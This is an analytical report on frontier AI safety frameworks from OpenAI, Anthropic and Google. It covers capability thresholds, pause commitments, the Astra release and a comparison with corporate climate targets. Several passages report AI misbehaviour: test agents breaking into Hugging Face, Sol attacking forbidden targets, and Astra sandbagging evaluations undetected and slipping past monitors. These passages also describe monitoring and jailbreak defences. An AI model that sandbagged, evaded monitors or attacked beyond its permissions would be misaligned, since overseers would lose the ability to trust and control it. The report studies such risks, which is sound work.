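To check that promise, the developer would have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack each year, what share of them will get past its safeguards, and how much the model improves their chances. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, 1 percent get past the safeguards, and the model adds 10 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. The added risk is then 10 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about one in a hundred each year. If there is only one attempt every ten years, it is one in ten thousand. The estimate changes a hundredfold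 with the number of attempts, which nobody knows. A capability test covers only the last of the three factors, but that is the one a developer can measure in-house before release.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended deciding on an acceptable level of risk, using it to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those capability thresholds to make decisions.

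Companies mostly skipped the first step, at least in public. Karnofsky noted at the end of 2024 that they had presented their triggers without explaining how they arrived at them. Karnofsky didn't mean this as a criticism, since thorough research could have taken years, but without an explanation outsiders can't tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

The process still ends with a judgement about risk. OpenAI may release a model that reaches one of its thresholds if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm would be sufficiently small. For legal purposes, OpenAI's governance framework uses a much lower bar for harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage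 from a single incident, but it doesn't give an acceptable probability either.

### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's 2025 framework applies two capability levels, "High" and "Critical", to three areas. "High" is for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks, and "Critical" is for those that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | What High requires | Critical |
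|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before outside release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | As above, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside OpenAI | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
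| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Strong security | Fully automates AI research |

At the High level, OpenAI must apply security controls while developing the model but can leave misuse safeguards until release. The Critical level requires safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The promised halt to development applies in all three areas. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. The framework therefore promised to halt development of the most dangerous models but did not list what would end the halt.

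OpenAI expected to fill the gap before any model got that far. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that by September the company had placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under the existing definition. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges the company's safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misbehaviour after release.

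### Anthropic's three columns

The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The three columns of its central table list the triggers, what Anthropic plans to do, and what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Trigger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic training in making and using known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve present protections, such as automatic filters and access controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, through use or theft of the model |
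| A substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
| AI that people rely on heavily, with the access and ability to commit serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
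| Automation or dramatic acceleration of research in key fields, with tests for now only on AI research | Security research, central logs, alignment assessments, better attack testing and published risk reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users, the developer's own insiders and the models themselves |

The right-hand column has the form of the if-then commitments Karnofsky described, but Anthropic doesn't commit to it. This makes little difference in the first row, because Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation continuously. The difference between what is recommended and what Anthropic promises is largest in the last row, where the recommendation calls for protection even against a rogue chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot make guarantees on its own about the safety of AI that advanced, because a developer that paused alone might leave AI development to less careful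 ones.

Anthropic has also stopped listing specific controls for future models because it found that approach too rigid. The recommendations instead require an argument that the risk is low, and the developer can choose how to make it. This brings them closer to a risk threshold, though without a numerical limit. The flexibility should help a developer adapt to unforeseen threats, but it makes the commitment harder to check. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and would prefer third parties to judge.

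Anthropic's trigger for AI research shows how hard it can be to define a capability. The trigger is met if models replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples computing power and triples the efficiency of algorithms, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

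OpenAI's Critical level is similarly triggered by either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The two companies' speed thresholds aren't directly comparable, because they measure progress differently and start from different baselines. As warnings, both have the same weakness. OpenAI could confirm the faster pace only after several months, when its models would already be several steps further on. Anthropic's threshold also covers a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed, but in July 2026 the company clarified that the trigger doesn't apply if AI is speeding up research while overall progress stays level or slows for other reasons. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

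The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the Carnegie Endowment paper describes, followed the same general pattern. It defined "Critical Capability Levels" and listed possible safeguards, but let Google decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level. If a model reached a warning line before its safeguards were ready, Google would either pause further work or take extra steps such as more precise tests. This gave Google more discretion than OpenAI or Anthropic had at the time. Google intended to map levels to safeguards in a later version.

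### When the promise depends on rivals

A developer that stops while its competitors carry on may lose its market without making anyone safer. Early proposals dealt with this through an escape clause, which lets a developer relax its commitments if rivals don't match them. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests wording that would let a developer stop complying if someone not bound by similar commitments is close to building more capable models, and refers readers to METR for more detailed language. Karnofsky hoped in 2024 that this situation was not imminent, because the developers likely to lead the next generation of models had all shown interest in such commitments.

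OpenAI's version is narrower. It applies only once another developer has released or developed a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this. OpenAI may then lower its requirements in that area if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

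These are real constraints, but the last one, about overall risk, is weaker than it sounds because it depends on what the least careful developer does. Once an unprotected model is available, the condition is easier to meet, since a second one adds less danger than the first did. If several developers reason this way, each may add only a little risk, but the total may still be large.

Anthropic's present policy reverses the escape clause, so its promises to delay no longer apply by default but only in the circumstances set out in Appendix A. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will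 match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, again delaying if necessary. "Highly capable" means that the model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so neither promise covers a model that is dangerous only because of its abilities in biology.

Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. It doesn't promise to delay anything to do this.

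The most worrying case may be a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors are safe, so neither of its promises to delay applies. It says it would strongly consider pausing anyway, but it hasn't promised to. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead largely because its own contribution is relatively small, its board and its oversight trust must both approve the risk report.

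The two designs also differ when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing. The developer remains bound under an escape clause but not under Appendix A, where the promise takes effect only if there is clear or strong evidence. Anthropic says that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether one of the scenarios applies. Rivals could provide that information by publishing good evidence of their own safety, but a company that would prefer Anthropic to stay free of the obligation has no reason to do so.

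## What happened when capability triggers were reached?

Anthropic broke some of its own rules before any of its models had reached a major trigger. In October 2024, about a year after adopting its policy, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and disclosed four lapses. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tests of how well a model works unsupervised without amending the policy, although one reading of the policy required an amendment. Some tests did too little to draw out the model's full abilities, and the tests in one area couldn't establish the sixfold margin between current models and the threshold.

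Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and a three-day lapse does seem minor. It began to track the elicitation gaps systematically, but in two of the four cases it responded to the breach by relaxing the rule. It doubled the interval between tests to six months, so that staff wouldn't rush them, and gave up the sixfold margin. It defended giving up the margin on the grounds that models were improving smoothly with scale, though it conceded that it might need quantitative predictions later.

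### Biology at Anthropic, May 2025

The first major trigger concerned models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. For these, Anthropic had promised a package of protections called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. It activated the package in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, according to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). (Karnofsky had joined Anthropic full-time that January to work on the policy, but wrote the post in a personal capacity.)

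Nobody had found that a model was dangerous. More than nine months later, after much work, including a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Anthropic's plans from October 2024 already included access controls for different kinds of user, classifiers (automatic filters) that screen requests and answers in real time, and slower checks by a stronger model. They also included a procedure for patching new jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Karnofsky believes that without the policy Anthropic would not have become as good at resisting jailbreaks on these topics. Much of the work was coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into production systems, someone had to decide on customers' requests for exemptions, and partners that served the models on other platforms had to run the same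 filters. A public goal made it easier to get busy people to help. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The security half of ASL-3 went less well, partly because staff disagreed about what it required. Some thought Anthropic had to prevent even a sophisticated employee with authorised access to the model weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees. Karnofsky suspects Anthropic would meet this less demanding version without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic adopted the less demanding version by amending a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders generally, rather than only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change may have been sensible, but it meant that Anthropic was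 still deciding what the safeguard had to achieve in the month it was due.

Activating a safeguard also did not guarantee that it worked. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company raised its past estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon, though no higher than "low". Eleven months is a long time for a gap in the classifiers, because they were the part of ASL-3 that the policy had done most to bring about.

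### OpenAI's High ratings

In June 2025, as its models approached the High level that served as its biology trigger, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and additional security. In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. *GPT-5.4 System Card*, a commentary on a later release, traces the cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from that month, and describes GPT-5.4, released in March, as the first general-purpose model to have them.

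By 9 July the High rating had become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in a new family as High in both areas, including a lower-cost one. The strongest, Sol, could find software flaws and pieces of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), but in tests it couldn't complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI set Sol's filters to block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. It accepted that the filters would also obstruct some harmless users, who could retry their requests on a weaker model.

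The trigger worked much as OpenAI had promised, but the High level doesn't require a great sacrifice, because a developer can build the filters alongside the model and release both together.

### The threshold that Anthropic could barely rule out

Anthropic's trigger for AI research caused trouble even though no model officially reached it. Under the policy in force at the start of 2026, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model that pursued the wrong goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

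On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had anticipated this problem when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, and had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model from then on. It therefore published one for Opus 4.6 without declaring the threshold crossed, and METR (2026) reviewed it. This was a good way to handle the doubt, since an unnecessary report wastes some staff time but does little other harm.

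Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, replaced its two levels for AI research with a single one that kept the higher level's definition, a doubling of AI progress. As GovAI notes, the company also stopped committing to an affirmative case, although its regular risk reports may include some of the same material.

The timing looks bad because Anthropic removed a threshold just as it was losing the ability to show that the threshold hadn't been crossed. But the change probably wasn't a reaction to Opus 4.6, because Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year.

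### The grey zone, and the pressure it creates

Karnofsky's case for the rewrite starts with the grey zone, where a company can prove neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. The early proposals assumed that tests would reveal a single threshold, which models would reach before companies were imposing serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. METR's original proposal said that a developer that continued past the threshold because of its rivals should tell its staff, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 convinced Karnofsky that there might be no such threshold. The company entered the grey zone in May 2025 and was still in it the following February.

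A cautious stop clause takes effect when a company can no longer prove that its system is safe. On this account, governments and rivals would respond only to proof that the system is dangerous, which may come much later or never. A company that stopped alone before then would bear the full burden and might seem to be raising a false alarm.

The problem became severe at the next levels. People generally took the old policy to mean that once models reached the higher thresholds for weapons or AI research, Anthropic would have to protect the models' weights from state-backed attackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready except by pausing AI development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect was similar. He cites a study by RAND, an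 American research institute, which judged its highest level of security to be "currently not possible". Staff could pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope that models didn't reach the thresholds.

Under those rules, an honest finding could badly damage the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wished it weren't there. His account deserves some weight because it doesn't flatter his employer, though it also supports the change he wanted.

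In May 2026 the outside reviewer METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

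If Anthropic was too slow to declare that threshold crossed, uncertainty may explain it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Fear of a compulsory pause can't be the main reason, because crossing the threshold no longer triggered one under the new policy. Outsiders other than METR can hardly settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

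### Why Anthropic removed the promise to pause

The biggest change in version 3.0 was that it removed the implied promise to pause. Karnofsky says that a pause by one company was never a core goal of these policies. He wanted the policies to make developers work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks none of that needs an unbreakable promise, because a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a goal it has announced.

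He concluded from ASL-3 that goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks was such a goal, unlike security against the strongest states. Both the industry-wide recommendations and the more modest goals in the roadmap are based on that reasoning. Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit, as it made explicit in April 2026.

Anthropic could have kept the old promise and used its escape clause when the time came. Karnofsky argues against this because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow, and because using the clause would probably have taught other developers that nobody would be alarmed if they scrapped a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for many people thinking the promise was firmer than it was.

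The two researchers who assessed the new policy for GovAI were rather negative about it at first but became more positive. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. The company would have faced public scrutiny for breaking its old promise, and keeping it would have credibly shown that it took the danger seriously. A report in which the company admits unacceptable risk and then justifies release won't have the same effect.

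GovAI's researchers were less troubled than some critics because they had never thought a pause was likely, and because the promise had always been conditional. In 2023 the escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version extended it to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Relying on that clause would have given Anthropic a reason to play down its own contribution to the risk. On balance, the researchers prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that nobody would carry out. But they think Anthropic could have added firm commitments that were easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for the release of very capable models. They also argue that a company that blames its difficulties on collective action problems should push harder for regulation, which seems fair.

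A commenter on Karnofsky's post rejected the strategy itself, arguing that conditional rules had won less political support than direct ones, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI or a moratorium on building data centres. The commenter had seen no serious proposal for connecting capability tests to lawmaking, and thought advocates should have spent 2024 and 2025 making the case about existential risk directly to policymakers. Karnofsky replied that Californian law and the EU's code of practice both contain significant elements of the conditional approach, while attempts to slow AI down directly had gained little.

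Neither Karnofsky nor his critic can point to a strong record. Karnofsky draws on companies' frameworks for his examples, but he concedes in his post that no law has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause in specified circumstances. The critic's examples are mostly proposals. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which counts only if one accepts the critic's view that it regulates risk directly because it imposes duties on developers as soon as it applies.

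### Astra

Karnofsky also predicted in February that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI tested that prediction within six months. It promises to halt development at its Critical level, but not at High.

In an accident during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, was not involved, but soon afterwards it did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the Critical level.

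| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability; paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
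| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

The capability trigger caused only part of the slowdown. The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning on models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's September account attributes that pause to the Hugging Face break-in, although on 18 August the company had attributed the general slowdown to both the break-in and the doubts about Astra. The break-in also led OpenAI to suspend research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and to check each workload before letting it resume.

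The finding about Astra led OpenAI to pause work that didn't meet the new security rules. Some training and testing met them and continued. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting, with safety and alignment work at the front of the queue. OpenAI held back certain larger runs for longer, but these were for future versions of Astra. In September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

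So OpenAI never stopped work on Astra altogether. It can argue that it kept its promise, because the framework required a halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it announced stricter controls along with the finding. A stop clause with that wording can expire almost at once. The framework still had some effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

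The wording of the trigger also mattered. OpenAI acted on 7 August because it couldn't rule the capability out. It confirmed the capability only on 1 September, in the same post where it declared the safeguards sufficient. If the company had waited for confirmation, it would have started responding at about the time it actually finished.

Even confirming that a trigger had been reached involved judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts gave the model a goal and ordinary research tools but no ideas for how to reach the goal. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser's protections, but the version tested turned out to lack some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to break out of the official release. It also found a way to take over a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

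Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one of its test suites, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra failed all seven of the hardest challenges. Since OpenAI's threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", the company could have argued that Astra fell short, but it didn't. That is evidence against the idea that developers will always find a way to argue that a trigger hasn't been reached. But OpenAI lost weeks by declaring that this trigger had been reached, while Karnofsky's colleagues faced a pause that might have lasted years.

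OpenAI used the time to isolate risky workloads from the internet and from each other, encrypt saved copies of Astra and require alignment tests before staff could use the model. It also built a new monitoring system. OpenAI says detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. From 7 August, OpenAI required it whenever Astra used tools.

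OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly but heavily restricted its cyber abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company announced access for a limited set of organisations on the first day, and for paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the default version could help with defensive jobs such as checking code for flaws, but blocked the creation of exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities first, and wider access for defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the restriction also prevents some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities.

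Twenty-seven days passed between the first announcement and the release. The delay is hard to see in OpenAI's publication dates, since Astra came out eight weeks after the GPT-5.6 system card and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out eleven weeks after Astra. Karnofsky's prediction was about significant slowdowns, so it probably still holds, but OpenAI did make real sacrifices and accept a short delay. No developer has yet faced a trigger whose safeguards would take years to build.

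### Safeguards or limited capability?

A model may pose little risk because its safeguards work, or because it couldn't do much harm without them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses both arguments to assess misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their makers didn't intend. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knows about. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed.

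Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An incident that Anthropic did disclose also suggests weak monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists it as a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

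The review was fairly lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. If the reviewers are right, the low rating is little evidence of whether Anthropic's safeguards would hold against a more capable model, and it will become less reassuring with each new model.

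OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber risk, so it can't argue that the model is safe because its capabilities are limited. Its case has to rest on the safeguards and the model's own behaviour, and some of the evidence is encouraging. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In OpenAI's simulation of the conditions that led to the Hugging Face break-in, Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after forbidden targets about half the time (the company has published figures of both 56 and 48 percent), and Astra never did.

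The monitoring results are more worrying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that some of the monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide, and overall Astra broke fewer security rules than its predecessor. But Astra is harder to monitor, even though a more capable model needs better monitoring. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

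## What happened when dated commitments fell due?

Many companies had set emissions targets for 2020, so researchers could study a large batch of promises that all expired at once. Jiang and colleagues did so in a paper that *Nature Climate Change* published in January 2025. They took 1,041 companies that had reported a 2020 target to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies, and traced how each target ended. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the results. Eighty-eight companies reported that they had failed. Another 320 stopped reporting on their target or moved it into the future, and the researchers classed these targets as having "disappeared". That leaves 633 companies, or 61 percent, that met theirs. (Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?* has two of these figures the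 wrong way round, with 88 successes and 633 failures.)

The companies that did not report a result had done much worse than those that did. Only 12 percent of the companies that disclosed a result had failed. Among the 320 disappeared targets, Jiang and colleagues checked 117 for cuts in absolute emissions, and found that 63 percent of those companies would have missed their targets. If the same rate held for the 203 they didn't check, which is only a guess, about 28 percent of the whole sample failed.

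Still, more than a third of the 117 would have succeeded, so a company that drops a target isn't always hiding a failure. In 2017, Finnair promised to cut its emissions intensity by about 17 percent between 2013 and 2020. Its 2020 financial statements didn't mention that target, but the airline had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

The true record may be worse than 28 percent. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies choose whether to answer CDP's questionnaire. Those that expect to do badly may be less willing to respond. The pandemic also cut travel and output in 2020, which must have helped some companies meet absolute targets.

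The companies faced almost no consequences for missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues found no change, on average, in negative press coverage, share prices, shareholder resolutions or sustainability ratings. Few people knew about the failures. None of the companies issued a press release about missing its target, and only 26 of the 78 company reports examined acknowledged the miss. A search of two business news databases found coverage of the missed targets for only three of the 88 companies.

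Trellis reports that FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear all got negative press after admitting they had missed their targets, and that the share prices of FedEx and Kraft Heinz then fell relative to the market. These few cases don't prove much. But the researchers also found that companies had gained good press and better ratings when they announced their targets, so a company that expects to miss its target has a reason to keep quiet.

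### Targets for 2025 and 2030

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count yet for targets that ended in 2025. BSR, a sustainability organisation that works with companies, reports that some companies missed their 2025 milestones but doesn't say how many. Others changed the date. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) reports that the Swiss bank UBS moved a 2025 target to 2035 and disclosed the change on page 44 of a sustainability report.

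The outlook for later targets isn't good either. In *Emission Impossible*, a report for the business research group The Conference Board, Jones (2026) looked at large American companies in the S&P 500. Of those with a target for direct emissions, 58 percent reported flat or rising direct emissions between 2021 and 2025. The figure was 62 percent for value-chain targets and 40 percent for purchased electricity. These companies may still meet their targets, since a company might be planning to close its dirtiest plant in 2029. But only 24 percent of the sustainability executives whom The Conference Board polled were confident across most of their targets, and 55 percent named cost or competition for capital as a likely reason to adjust or delay one. AI has also made targets harder to meet. Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose 34 percent in 2025, and data centres were a major cause.

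Even when emissions fall, the target may not be the reason. In *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025) used a panel of more than 700 companies to compare those that had SBTi-approved targets with similar companies that didn't, before and after adoption. A small group of early adopters improved after four or five years, but companies with targets didn't consistently do better overall. Most had adopted their targets only in 2020 or 2021, so it was too early for a firm conclusion. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, are slightly more hopeful. They found little evidence of large or immediate cuts after companies adopted long-term net zero targets, but their estimates are consistent with gradual cuts, and some of the more demanding management practices improved at around the same time.

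Comparisons like these can miss a real effect. Aldy and colleagues imagine two companies that look identical, except that only one pays a carbon price. That company cuts its emissions because of the price, and the other makes the same cut because of its own target. A researcher who did not account for the carbon price would see equal emissions and conclude that the target had no effect.

### Hitting a date without much progress

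A target is easiest to meet when a company has nearly reached it before setting it. In 2025 Salesforce set a 2030 target that requires little progress beyond what it had already made, according to Trellis' *It’s time we all come to grips with today’s emissions-reduction reality*. SBTi approval doesn't rule this out. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies met many approved targets within the year of approval, presumably because of cuts they had already made.

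Whether a company meets its target can depend on how it reports emissions from its electricity. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, while the market-based method counts the company's contracts, including certificates it buys from renewable generators. Between 2021 and 2025 the median for S&P 500 companies fell by about 39 percent on the first method and 59 percent on the second. A company that followed both medians would miss a 50 percent target on the first method and beat it on the second. Jones notes that several companies, including NVIDIA and T-Mobile, reported zero market-based emissions in 2025 although their location-based emissions were substantial. The contracts may help to pay for clean power, but that power needn't be supplied when and where the company uses electricity. Proposed changes to the accounting rules would require better evidence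 that it is.

A company can also change what it counts. If it sells a high-emitting factory, its own emissions fall even though the factory keeps running under a new owner. Accounting rules generally call for companies to restate their base year after a big sale, which should limit this tactic. Changes in method are harder to police because many are improvements. New emission factors for transport recently altered the path of eBay's value-chain emissions, and the company had to choose between using the better figures and keeping its results comparable with earlier years.

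A company can also leave its cuts until just before the deadline, because under the usual rules only emissions in the target year count. Some companies postpone the deadline itself. HSBC moved net zero for its own operations from 2030 to 2050, and PepsiCo moved its net zero date from 2040 to 2050, so neither can miss its new date for many years. Net Zero Tracker, which follows such pledges, found that the world's 30 largest food and agriculture companies had about as many climate targets in 2025 as before, but were dropping or delaying short-term ones while longer-term ones became more common.

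Some changes to targets are fair. Jones distinguishes a "technical recalibration", which updates the measurements and keeps the ambition, from a "feasibility reset", which changes the date or level because the original assumptions no longer hold. A "strategic retreat" lowers the ambition or removes the target without a credible replacement. Outsiders can tell which has happened only if the company keeps the old target visible and explains the change. Tatlow recommends doing both, and publicising the change as widely as the original target. Few companies do this. Shell printed its old 2030 target beside the weaker new one, but in small print on page 49.

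### Anthropic's roadmap

By that standard, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is unusually easy to track. The company set its first goals on 19 February 2026. It keeps a dated log of changes to them and preserves the original wording of closed goals in an archive called *Previous goals*.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
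| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no dated goal followed |
| Plan a mock high-security research environment: list the components, estimate costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
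| Check systematically that training and behaviour fit Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as the people in its bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Publish a proposal on outside evaluators embedded in AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
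| Keep central records of critical AI development and have AI search them | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Make a strong majority of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due; two areas added in October |

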